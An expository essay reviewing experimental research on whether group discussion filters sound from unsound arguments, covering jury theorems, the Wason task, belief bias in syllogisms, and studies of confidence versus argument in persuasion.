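# Small-group discussion as a filter for sound and unsound arguments

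## What the claim is and how it is tested

Small-group discussion is talk among a few people who try to settle a question together, such as jurors deciding on a verdict or intelligence analysts making a forecast. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for decades. Political theorists follow the results closely because many of them think citizens should reason with one another before they decide. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, Mercier and Landemore describe conflicting findings. Groups sometimes decide better than individuals and sometimes worse, and discussion sometimes brings opinions together and sometimes drives them to extremes.

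One explanation of the successes is that discussion works as a filter. Someone puts forward an argument, the others look for faults in it, and the group discards the faulty ones. Discussion filters arguments if members hold correct answers more often afterward because sound arguments survived criticism and unsound ones did not.

The claim is partly about correctness and partly about causes. A group can be correct only about a question whose answer does not depend on what the group decides. Researchers also judge discussions by other standards, such as mutual respect or consensus, but a respectful group can reach consensus on something false. Mercier and Landemore concede that nobody may ever know for certain whether some political decisions, such as going to war in Iraq, were right, but they argue that such questions still have better and worse answers. Correctness also includes believing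 true claims, so a group whose members end up doubting everything has not separated sound arguments from unsound ones.

The part about causes is harder to establish. Suppose that three people estimate how many students attend the University of California at Irvine, and one of them teaches there. The other two adopt her figure of about 30,000. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) uses this case to illustrate deference to expertise. The group has become more accurate, but nobody examined an argument, and the two might have adopted a wrong number just as readily. *How Much Group is Necessary?* (Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) gives an example in which a reason does rule out an answer. Someone puts the population of New York City at 200 million, and a companion replies that the whole United States has only about 320 million people. The paper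 adds that people would find it much harder to argue about whether the city has 6 million or 7 million inhabitants. Discussion might therefore filter out gross errors but not small ones.

Mercier and Landemore's definition of deliberation fits this second part. One person makes an argument from her point of view, and another evaluates it from his. He replies with an argument that bears on hers, and she evaluates it in turn. Each must be willing to be persuaded by the other's argument. By this definition, someone who listens only to find a rebuttal is not deliberating.

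The question matters more now that AI systems can persuade people. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write arguments and hold a conversation, can make the same case to a great many people separately. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, cites studies in which discussions with a chatbot had large and persistent effects on attitudes. There is no obvious reason why chatbots could persuade people only of true conclusions. People who have heard a persuasive false argument from a chatbot can still discuss it with one another, so it matters whether discussion would expose the error or spread it.

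### Four comparisons

An experimenter must rule out several mundane explanations for a group's success before attributing it to the arguments. Each of four comparisons rules out a different one.

The simplest test compares members' answers after discussion with their own answers before it. This can rule out the possibility that the group did well only because its members were already able. Much research on estimation doesn't collect individual answers after the discussion. Stern and colleagues point out that in the usual design, people answer alone and then as a group, and the study ends. That design cannot show whether any member learned something, because a member may go along with a joint answer without believing it.

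People may also improve after discussion simply because they had more time and a second attempt. To test for this, researchers can give other individuals the same time and the same number of attempts, alone. In Hastie and colleagues' "Solo" condition, three students sit in the same laboratory at separate terminals and answer each question three times without any contact. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes another method, in which everyone answers every question twice but the groups discuss only half of the questions. Private second thoughts can improve both halves, so any additional gain on the discussed half has to come from the discussion. These controls matter because, according to the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, the average of several estimates from one person can be more accurate than that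 person's best single estimate.

Comparing a group with its best member addresses a different difficulty, which is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who can find the answer. If each person has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem alone, the chance that at least one of five people can solve it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. To measure this baseline, researchers form a nominal group by combining the answers of people who never talked to each other, and count the problem as solved if any one of them solved it. Suppose that real groups of five solve the problem 60 percent of the time. That is double the typical member's rate but well below 83 percent, so in at least 23 groups out of 100, the discussion failed to bring out or keep a solution that some member could have found alone.

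In *Too close or too far hurts*, Meslec and Curseu call it weak synergy when a group outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best member. The filter claim does not require strong synergy. Members often cannot tell beforehand which of them is right, so a group that reliably settles on its best member's answer has somehow sorted good answers from bad ones. As the Irvine example shows, this result does not establish whether the group sorted them by argument or by reputation.

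The remaining explanation is that a group may succeed merely by pooling answers, since a vote or an average taken without discussion is often more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. Experimenters again use nominal groups to test this, this time taking the majority's answer or the mean. Other mechanical rules can also work. According to the Psychonomic Society's article, taking the more confident person's answer can reproduce the advantage of a talking pair on some tasks.

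An experimenter who makes all four comparisons may still not know whether members improved because they heard reasons or because they saw one another's answers. Hastie and colleagues therefore added a condition between silence and discussion, in which members saw their two teammates' judgments after each round but not the reasons behind them. In the full discussion condition, members received both. Of all the comparisons, the one between these two conditions comes closest to directly measuring what the arguments contribute.

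### Majorities that never talk

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, showed in 1785 how accurate a majority can be when its members judge separately. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, concerns a choice between two options of which one is correct. It rests on two assumptions: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

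P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n.

Here m is the smallest number of votes that makes a majority, k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through the case of three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. All three are right with probability 0.216. The majority is therefore right with probability 3 × 0.144 + 0.216 = 0.648, which is somewhat better than one voter alone.

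With five voters a majority needs at least three, and the sum has three terms:

| Voters who are right | Ways to pick them | Probability if p = 0.6 | Probability if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.346 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.259 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.010 |
| Majority right | | about 0.68 | about 0.32 |

Majority voting magnifies the voters' individual tendency to be right or wrong. If each of 25 voters has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority has an 84.6 percent chance, according to Siscoe. By symmetry, if each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right only 15.4 percent of the time, so asking one voter at random would be more reliable.

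Even generally sensible people can be wrong more often than not on some kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes accuracy over all questions from accuracy on a particular kind of question. A juror may be right about most defendants and still be wrong more often than not in trials where the witnesses lie and seem honest. In those trials, a bigger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. A persuasive false argument could put its audience in the same position.

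The theorem also explains why the comparisons must include a silent vote. Suppose five people, each right with probability 0.6, show hands and then all adopt the majority's view. Each is now right with probability 0.68. A before-and-after comparison would record a clear improvement even though nobody had considered any arguments.

### Averages that need no discussion

Something similar happens with numerical guesses. Stafford gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 324 metres. Suppose four people guess 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. Their errors are 224, 124, 176 and 476 metres, an average of 250. The mean of their guesses is 400 metres, which is off by 76 metres and closer than any of the four guesses.

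The mean is so accurate because two guesses are too low and two are too high, so the errors partly cancel. An average or majority of independent answers is often more accurate than a typical individual answer, a tendency called the wisdom of crowds. The best-known example comes from Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, who reported in 1907 that 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox at a show in Plymouth were scattered around the true value.

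Cancellation fails when everyone errs in the same direction. Had the four guessed 100, 150, 200 and 250 metres, their mean would have been 175 metres. That is off by 149 metres, the same as their average individual error, and the person who guessed 250 would have been closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about very large crowds. Their average is sure to approach the truth if the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average. The last condition is the most suspect, according to the entry.

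If the first four guessers talk and only settle on the middle of their guesses, all four will say 400 metres and the typical error will drop from 250 metres to 76. The result is evidence that discussion works as a filter only if they come closer than that, for instance because someone knows the height of another tower and can argue from it.

### What discussion adds and what it takes away

Hastie and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a group can be more accurate than one person. Voting and averaging reduce errors. Discussion can pool information and gives the group more people to check each inference, which voting cannot do. If each of three people knows a different fact, and the answer follows only from all three facts together, they may all vote for the wrong option unless they first tell each other what they know.

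Discussion should therefore help more with some questions than with others. People guessing the number of beans in a jar all have the same view of it, so they have little to tell one another. When American students estimate the population density of Switzerland, hardly anyone knows anything relevant. Hastie and colleagues expected discussion to help most between these two extremes, when members hold different pieces of evidence or when the answer takes several steps that others can check.

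However, averaging and voting rely on diverse and independent opinions, and discussion tends to reduce both diversity and independence, as Mercier and Claidière note in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*. Even without discussion, opinions may not be independent. Voters who mark their ballots in secret may all have read the same misleading evidence, so if one makes a mistake, the others are more likely to make it too. Discussion adds another source of dependence, because members hear each other's evidence and may simply copy each other's conclusions.

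Copying can make a majority less accurate. Theorists of voting sometimes model it with an opinion leader whom the others copy with some probability. In one example, five voters are each right with probability 0.6, and four of them copy the leader half of the time and judge for themselves otherwise. Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 0.68 to about 0.62, because when the leader is wrong the copied votes are wrong too.

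The Stanford entry nevertheless conjectures that deliberation usually does more good than harm. Participants become more alike, but each gains a wider range of evidence, which should raise individual accuracy. The entry allows for exceptions, such as groups that share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, but it does show how large a gain to look for. If discussion leaves all five members with the same opinion, their majority is only as accurate as that opinion. Discussion must then raise individual accuracy from 0.60 to above 0.68 for the group to do better than it would by voting without discussion. If accuracy rose only to 0.65, members would be right more often than before, but the group would decide less accurately than if it had voted without discussion.

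## How one correct member can convince a group

Voting cannot help a group when most of its members start out wrong. Some logic puzzles mislead almost everyone in the same way, yet groups often solve them after a few minutes of discussion. The most studied of these puzzles is a card problem that the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

### A puzzle with a provable answer

In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

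Most people choose E alone, or E and 2, but the correct answer is E and 7. Typically only about 10 percent of people find it, according to *Teams Make You Smarter* (Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues, 2010). Someone guessing at random would be right about 6 percent of the time, because there are 16 ways to take or leave the four cards. Psychologists usually attribute the error to a habit of looking for cases that fit the rule, or of simply picking the cards it mentions.

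Someone who understands the right answer can prove it to the others. She begins by asking what sort of card would break the rule, and they agree that only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would. Then she goes through the cards. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, so they have to turn it over. The K is a consonant, so it doesn't matter what is behind it. Most people go wrong on the 2, but because it is even, it can't break the rule whatever letter is behind it. (The rule does not claim that *only* vowels have even numbers behind them.) The 7 is odd, so a vowel behind it would break the rule, and they have to turn it over too. A listener who chose the 2 can check every step for himself.

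Patrick Laughlin, an American social psychologist, and his colleague Ellis set out in 1986 what makes a problem demonstrable, meaning that someone can prove its answer to others from knowledge and rules they already accept. They gave four conditions:

1. The members agree on a system of concepts and rules, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. They have enough information to find the answer within that system. A single equation with two unknowns fails this condition.
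3. The members who are wrong know enough about the system to recognize a correct answer when someone proposes it.
4. The members who are right have the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others why.

The second condition is mainly about the problem, but the other three depend on the people, so the same puzzle may be demonstrable in one group and not in another. For instance, a member who picked E and 7 by luck has the right answer but cannot demonstrate it.

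### From members' answers to a group answer

Researchers who know what each member answered alone can ask which decision rule best predicts the group's answer. Under *truth wins*, the group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it. *Truth-supported wins* requires at least two such members, on the idea that a lone dissenter needs an ally. Under *majority wins*, the group adopts whatever answer most members held before talking.

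Each rule gives a definite prediction. Suppose that each of n members has probability p of being right alone, independently of the others. Under truth wins the group fails only if all n are wrong, so its chance of success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same formula gave the nominal-group baseline. Truth-supported wins adds a second way to fail, which is that exactly one member is right:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

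The prediction for majority wins comes from Condorcet's formula. For groups of five, the three rules give very different results:

| Chance that one person is right | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 38% | 7% | under 1% |
| 25% | 76% | 37% | 10% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

Laughlin's research suggested that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer correct members a group needs to adopt it. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, describe his scale as running from mathematical and logical problems, for which one correct member should be enough, to matters of taste and value, which have no provable answer and which groups tend to settle by majority.

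### More correct groups than truth wins predicts

Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the Wason task to 32 people working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Nine percent of the individuals and 75 percent of the groups solved it. (*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) gives 70 percent for the "interactive group" condition.) If the groups had decided by majority, almost none would have succeeded.

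More groups were correct than even truth wins predicts. With p = 0.09, the chance that at least one member can solve the puzzle is 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38 percent, in a group of five and 1 − 0.91⁶, or 43 percent, in a group of six. Truth wins therefore predicts at most eight or nine correct groups out of 20, but 15 were correct. If every group had a 43 percent chance, 15 or more would succeed only about four times in a thousand. So it seems that some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

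However, this inference depends on the figure of 9 percent, which comes from only three people out of 32. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 percent to about 25 percent, and a true rate near the upper end would remove the gap. Truth wins predicts that 75 percent of groups of six will be correct if 21 percent of individuals can solve the puzzle, and that 75 percent of groups of five will be correct if 24 percent can. With a true rate of 21 percent, a sample of 32 people would contain three or fewer solvers about 7 percent of the time. Although that is unlikely, the chance is still too high for the gap to support a theory of group reasoning.

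Results from other samples do not rule out a higher rate either. Maciejovsky and colleagues tested two sets of 120 students at the University of Jena, and 20 percent of one set and 28 percent of the other solved the puzzle alone. Mercier and three co-authors ran the task in Japan in 2016, and Massolo and colleagues report their results as 20 percent correct alone and 63 percent in groups. At that solo rate, the truth-wins model predicts 59 percent for groups of four and 67 percent for groups of five, so one correct member convincing the rest might be enough to explain the Japanese result.

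### Groups that started without the answer

A more direct test is to look for groups in which everyone was wrong at first. Massolo and Traversi, in *Razonamiento colaborativo en una tarea de evaluación de argumentos*, list three studies of the Wason task that found such groups reaching the correct answer: Moshman and Geil's, one by Maciejovsky and Budescu, and one by Boku, Yama and Mercier. Groups can therefore do better than "truth wins" predicts, and the conclusion drawn from the 9 percent figure was right, although the inference was shaky.

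*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) is the largest collection of such cases, with 500 written conversations in which 1,579 people discussed the Wason task. Participants first chose their cards alone. They then joined a chat with about two others on average, where the researchers encouraged them to talk for five to seven minutes. Afterward each person submitted a revised choice. The share of correct answers rose from 11 percent to 33 percent, and in 43.8 percent of the groups that ended with a correct answer, nobody had begun with one.

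People who are all wrong can still reach the right answer through discussion, partly because wrong answers to this puzzle often contain part of the right one. Someone who chose E and 2 has one of the two necessary cards, and a teammate who chose only the 7 has the other. In an example from Karadzhov and colleagues, the members first agree on the same wrong answer. One of them then suggests considering a different answer, and the group ends up with the correct cards.

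If members build the answer from pieces, groups with more varied first answers should gain more. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, found this pattern in the same 500 conversations. They gave participants a quarter point for each card correctly chosen or left alone, and counted how many different answers each group started with. Groups with more varied answers improved more, whether or not anyone had started with the correct one. Groups of three or more also improved more than pairs, but group size did not help predict improvement once the researchers accounted for variety. Whether someone had started with the correct answer predicted improvement only weakly. This is partly to be expected, because a group with a correct member starts with a higher score and has less room to improve. The researchers also did not assign people to varied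 or uniform groups, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern.

The 43.8 percent figure counts a group as correct if at least one member ended with the right cards, so the others may have remained unconvinced. The study also had no comparison group of people who answered twice without talking, so some of these successes may have come from members rethinking the problem on their own.

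The same data contain evidence that correct members often failed to convince their groups. With 11 percent of participants right at first and an average of 3.16 members per group, truth wins predicts that about 31 percent will be right at the end. The actual figure was 33 percent, close to the prediction because two departures from truth wins roughly cancelled out. Groups that started with nobody right were common among the successes, and many correct members must have left some or all of their teammates with a wrong answer. If every correct member had convinced the rest, groups with such a member would have supplied nearly all of the correct final answers.

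Failures of this kind should be more common in DeliData than in a laboratory, and its success rate is well below Moshman and Geil's. Its groups were smaller, which lowers the rate that truth wins predicts; groups of five with the same solo rate would reach 44 percent. Most of the participants were also paid workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. An earlier pilot used the same procedure with 53 volunteers from a university psychology department, who went from 19 percent correct to 57 percent, more than the 46 percent or so that truth wins predicts for groups of their size. The volunteers wrote about 39 messages per conversation, against 28 among the paid workers, a difference that Karadzhov and colleagues attribute to dedication. Typing therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle. Laughlin and Ellis's fourth condition, which requires time and motivation, may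 explain more of the shortfall, though a pilot of 18 conversations is too small to settle this.

Transcripts like these are rare. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that researchers often credit correct members with demonstrating the answer to the rest, but that few studies have observed the groups directly. An experiment that records only answers cannot show whether anyone went through the four cards.

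### The same puzzle in an auction

People can also learn the answer to the Wason task from one another without any explanation. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, compared ordinary groups with auctions in which participants competed. According to Massolo and colleagues, half of the answers in ordinary groups were correct, compared with 9 percent among individuals. Participants learned as much in the auctions as in discussion, and what they learned helped them with new problems.

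Maciejovsky and colleagues describe the auctions in their later study, which used the same method. Four bidders each received play money and had one minute to bid on any combination of the four cards. Anyone who ended up with a correct pair earned a dividend. After each round, the experimenters privately told each bidder what he or she had earned, so a bidder could learn which cards earned a dividend without hearing any reasons. Maciejovsky and Budescu accordingly attribute the learning to feedback about earnings and to the pooling of information among bidders.

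It is less clear whether the bidders understood the answer or had only learned which cards paid. Nobody tells the members of an ordinary discussion group halfway through that the 7 pays and the 2 does not, so they need another way to tell good answers from bad.

The 2010 study tested this. Some people bid alone and others bid in pairs who could talk to each other, and both got the same kind of feedback. Afterward everyone worked alone on eight new versions of the task. The correct cards appeared in different positions, so remembering that the first and fourth cards had paid didn't help. After ten rounds of bidding, people who had failed the original puzzle solved 56 percent of the new ones if they had bid in a pair and 28 percent if they had bid alone. When another experiment allowed 30 rounds, the figures were 52 and 43 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Maciejovsky and colleagues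 suggest that the solo bidders had caught up by then. Talking to a partner thus seems to have helped people understand the task sooner, although with enough feedback they could come to understand it alone.

### When the correct member does not prevail

The Wason task uses arbitrary letters and numbers, about which nobody has an opinion. Massolo and Traversi used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, to test whether "truth wins" also holds for arguments about familiar things. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so an invalid syllogism can still have a true conclusion. People often overlook this and accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, a tendency known as belief bias.

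In the first experiment, 115 students judged eight syllogisms about everyday facts, first alone, then in groups of four or five, and then alone again. They were right 71 percent of the time at first, 78 percent in groups and 76 percent afterward. The improvement is much smaller than on the Wason task, partly because people choosing between "valid" and "invalid" start out much better. Massolo and Traversi report that the "truth wins" rule accounted for 78.64 percent of the group answers, "truth-supported wins" for 77.08 percent and "majority wins" for 69.27 percent, and they conclude that "truth wins" describes the groups best.

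The conclusion is weaker than it looks. Truth wins led truth-supported wins by only three of the 192 group answers, all cases in which a single correct member won over the group. Truth wins also predicts success for the eight other groups with a single correct member, and all eight answered wrongly. Lone correct members therefore prevailed in three cases out of 11, as Massolo and Traversi acknowledge in their Spanish-language report on the same students. That report breaks down the group answers by how many members had been right beforehand, so the rules can be scored on their failures as well as their successes. On that score, truth-supported wins correctly predicts 157 of the 192 answers and truth wins 152. Two correct members in a group of five prevailed in 14 cases out of 23.

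When there are only two possible answers, a member can easily pick the right one by luck and be unable to show why it is right. That may be why an ally made such a difference here. If two people independently reach the same judgment, it is more likely that at least one of them knows the reason for it.

Groups did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. One example was: some mammals have wings; all animals with wings fly; therefore some mammals do not fly. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises allow that every mammal has wings. According to the Spanish report, 43 percent of the students correctly rejected this argument when working alone, but only five of the 24 groups did. In eight groups, most members had rejected it beforehand, so a simple vote would have given the correct answer, but seven of those groups accepted the argument after discussion.

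Massolo and colleagues found the same weakness with different students, 119 of whom worked alone and 120 in groups. The groups were right about 81 percent of the valid syllogisms, against 68 percent for individuals. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the individuals did better, averaging 1.22 correct out of two against 0.99 for the groups. The researchers suggest that people who believe a conclusion look for a situation in which both it and the premises are true, and mistakenly call the argument valid if they find one. A group has more people looking, so it is more likely to find one. To follow the proof that the argument is invalid, everyone has to take seriously a world in which all mammals have wings. Some members may not have seen why such a world was relevant, and if so, their groups did not meet Laughlin and Ellis's third condition.

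In a second experiment, Massolo and Traversi kept the logical forms but changed the subject to abortion, which Argentina had legalized in 2020 after a heated debate. Groups again did better than individuals, with 77 percent correct against 67 percent. This time "majority wins" fitted better than "truth wins," accounting for 48 percent of the correct group answers against 21 percent. The researchers suspect that members tried to persuade each other of a position on abortion instead of explaining the logic, though they call this explanation highly speculative.

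The evidence that truth wins on factual matters but loses on political ones is weak. The percentages from the two experiments are not comparable, because those in the first refer to all group answers and those in the second only to correct ones. A simpler comparison suggests the opposite. When only one member had been right about an abortion syllogism, the group reached the correct answer in seven cases out of 17, slightly better than three out of 11. In another five cases, a group was correct although none of its members had been. The sample also contained little disagreement, since 92 percent of the students supported abortion rights and about two thirds of the groups had no opponent in them.

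Groups were worse than individuals at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions their members disliked. Individuals rejected 77 percent of these arguments and groups rejected 65 percent. When the members judged the arguments alone again, they rejected only 61 percent. This does not fit the suggested explanation that members argued for their own side, which should have made groups better at rejecting these arguments.

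Groups can fall short of the "truth wins" standard even without political disagreement. Zhang reports an experiment with the "Acquiring a Company" game, in which a buyer makes an offer for a firm. In the usual form of the game, the seller knows what the firm is worth and the buyer does not, so a seller who accepts an offer may be getting rid of a bad firm. When group members disagreed about how much to offer, they settled on the median proposal rather than the best one. Groups that compromised this way still did better than individuals in a simple version of the game, but they did worse in a more difficult version.

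## Why people change their minds in discussion

Group members who come to agree on the right answer may have changed their minds for different reasons. Some may have understood an argument, while others may have trusted whoever sounded most confident or gone along with the majority. Discussion filters sound arguments from unsound ones only if people change their minds mainly because of the arguments.

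The three explanations make different predictions about two kinds of group:

| What changes minds | One member is right and the rest are wrong | The most confident member is wrong and someone else is right |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The group adopts her answer if she can explain it | The group rejects his answer once someone shows why it is wrong |
| Confidence | The group adopts her answer only if she is the most confident | The group adopts his answer |
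| Majority | The group rejects her answer | The group adopts his answer only if most members already share it |

It is hard to tell whether people are persuaded by the arguments or by the speaker's confidence, because people who are right also tend to be more confident. If the most confident member is right and convinces the others, either could be the cause. Groups in which the correct member was not the most confident can help separate the two.

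Some earlier research on such groups pointed to confidence as the reason people change their minds. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), describe a study in which Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy math problems. In 24 pairs the more confident partner was right, and all 24 adopted that answer. In another 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of them adopted the wrong answer, although some of those pairs may have had no correct member to follow. Aramovich and Larson likewise found that confidence mattered more than correctness during discussion, partly because members who alone had the right answer but were unsure of it tended not to speak up.

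Trouche and colleagues questioned this evidence because, on multiple-choice questions, some of the unsure members with the right answer may only have guessed it. A guesser's failure to convince anyone does not show that arguments don't change minds. In most of their own experiments, Trouche and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

### A single argument on paper

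Trouche and colleagues first tested whether an argument could change minds without a speaker. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

After answering each problem, the students read a printed explanation from another student. Those who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. Those who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

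A larger experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

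The 215 participants, recruited online, rated their confidence in their answer on a nine-point scale from "Not confident at all" to "As confident as the things I'm most confident about." The scale had several points for strong confidence because people are often very sure of wrong answers to such puzzles. Participants also wrote down their reason and rated its quality on a seven-point scale, then read an argument against their answer.

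The researchers set aside people with unusual answers or justifications, which left 19 participants who had solved the puzzle and 166 who had given the usual wrong answer. None of the 19 changed their minds. Of the 166, 65 (39 percent) switched to the right answer, and 62 of those could explain why it was right.

Confidence did not seem to keep people from changing their minds. Of the more confident half, 42 percent switched, compared with 36 percent of the less confident half, a difference that chance could explain. Among people who thought highly of the reason for their own answer, 46 percent switched, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough for some people to see its point at once, before they could think of objections.

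This finding may not hold in conversation. In *Efekt vrste grupne interakcije na točnost rasuđivanja* (Lovrec, 2023), 104 psychology students in Rijeka solved reasoning problems alone, met in groups of three, and then answered alone again. The less confident students were more likely to change their answers.

Trouche and colleagues also checked whether the argument's wording, rather than its logic, had persuaded people. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which really cannot be determined. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed her mind after reading the argument for "yes" from the original question. In another check, they randomly chose five arguments that participants had written for the right answer, and 49 percent of the people who had been wrong switched.

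These experiments provide less evidence about how well people resist false arguments. People who had solved the puzzle had probably already considered the obvious answer and seen why it was wrong, so an argument for that answer contained nothing new to them. An unfamiliar false argument might have been more persuasive.

### When the correct member was not the most confident

In a discussion, people can show their confidence through tone and manner, which readers of a printed argument can't see. Trouche and colleagues therefore gave the Paul and Linda puzzle to 98 students in Neuchâtel. The students solved it alone, then in groups of three to five that had to reach a consensus. After exclusions, 22 groups with 87 members remained. The share of people with the right answer rose from 22 percent to 63 percent.

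Eleven groups contained at least one person who had been right at the start, and all 11 adopted the right answer. Confidence did not decide the outcome in four of them, where a more confident member had been wrong or a correct member had been less confident than another member. In five groups, one correct member convinced colleagues who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. The researchers excluded one group that failed despite having a correct member. Its members had argued that widowers and people in civil unions might be neither married nor unmarried. Counting it as a failure would make the result 11 out of 12.

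In a second group experiment, 151 French children aged about ten worked on three arithmetic problems. In one, three birds take 30 minutes to fly around a mountain, and the children had to say how long four birds would take. (The answer is 30 minutes.) In another, they had to work out the total number of books on a shelf from one book's position counted from each end. On these two problems, 15 discussions included a child who had already been right, and 14 of them ended with the right answer. In ten of the 15, the children who were right were not more confident on average than those who were wrong, but nine of those ten discussions still ended with the right answer.

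The third problem went differently. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. Many people say €10, because they think he lost €10 when he bought the stamp back for more than he had sold it for. Of the 13 groups that included a child with the right answer, only eight settled on it. In four groups, the side with the right answer was less confident on average, and it prevailed in only one of them.

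The children who were right had good reasons, since they had added up the payments correctly. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children could not explain what was wrong with the other calculation. A listener would then have heard two plausible arguments with no way to choose between them, and might reasonably have judged by the speakers' confidence. The researchers say this explanation needs further testing, but they cite a study of undergraduates in which the share giving the common wrong answer fell from 46 percent to 12 percent when the collector traded two different objects instead of the same one twice.

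To find out whether the students in Neuchâtel had understood the answer or merely gone along with it, the researchers gave each of them two new puzzles to solve alone. One had the same logic as the original but concerned neighbors and dogs. The other looked similar, but its answer really could not be determined, so someone who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Thirty-four students (39 percent) solved both, compared with the 22 percent who had solved the original puzzle alone.

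Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. Nineteen of the 55 had been right from the start. Even if all 19 solved both puzzles, at least 12 of the 36 newly convinced students did too. Only three of the 32 students whose groups had remained wrong solved both. So discussion seems to have given some people a real understanding of the problem, although perhaps as many as two thirds of the newly convinced could not yet apply it to new puzzles.

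The children solved new versions of their problems about as often after hearing the right answer in a group discussion as after an explanation from the experimenter. The success rates were 63, 56 and 44 percent after discussion and 57, 55 and 57 percent after the explanation. The comparison is somewhat biased toward discussion, because it counts only groups in which a child had the right answer to share.

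### Seeing answers without hearing reasons

None of this rules out the possibility that people change their minds simply because they see what others have answered. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tested this in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017) with 226 students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone worked on the bat-and-ball problem and the Paul and Linda puzzle, first alone and then with up to eight neighbors. Neighbors could talk to each other in six of the groups, but could only look at each other's written answers in the other six. The students recorded their current answer every minute.

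In the groups that talked, the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) grew by a factor of about 2.5 per minute on both problems. In the silent groups, the odds grew by a factor of about 1.16 on the bat-and-ball problem and hardly at all on the other. Seeing neighbors' answers helped no more than continuing to think alone.

The right answer could spread from a small minority. In one group only two of 14 students had it before the discussion, and in another only three of 24. The students they convinced then convinced others. But one group started the discussion with nobody who had the right answer, and none of its members found it.

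People in the groups that talked could hear each other's confidence as well as their arguments, so comparing discussion with silence does not isolate the effect of the arguments. Claidière and colleagues separated these influences in further online experiments. The correct answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle is "yes". When they told some participants that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given that answer, nobody who had given the usual wrong answer changed it. When participants also read an argument for each answer, 62 percent switched to the right answer if the majority supported it and 47 percent if the majority opposed it. Chance could explain the difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of the majority. People may also pay more attention to colleagues across a table than to 50 strangers on a website, and majorities do sway people on some other tasks.

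Authority had a larger effect. When the experimenters told participants only that "yes" was correct, 39 percent of those who had been wrong accepted it. When they also gave an argument, 78 percent did. However, only seven of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could give a complete explanation, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read the argument. People who accept an answer only on an expert's word therefore often can't explain it to someone else who doubts it.

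Good arguments, by contrast, can stay persuasive when retold. Claidière and colleagues had people read an argument, decide whether to change their answer, and write an argument of their own for the next participants. The arguments were as persuasive after eight rounds as at the beginning. Many writers reconstructed the argument instead of copying it. In a separate experiment, 18 of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument then wrote a complete one. However, the researchers passed on only complete arguments from people who had changed their minds, so the first experiment shows only that a sound argument can last through retelling.

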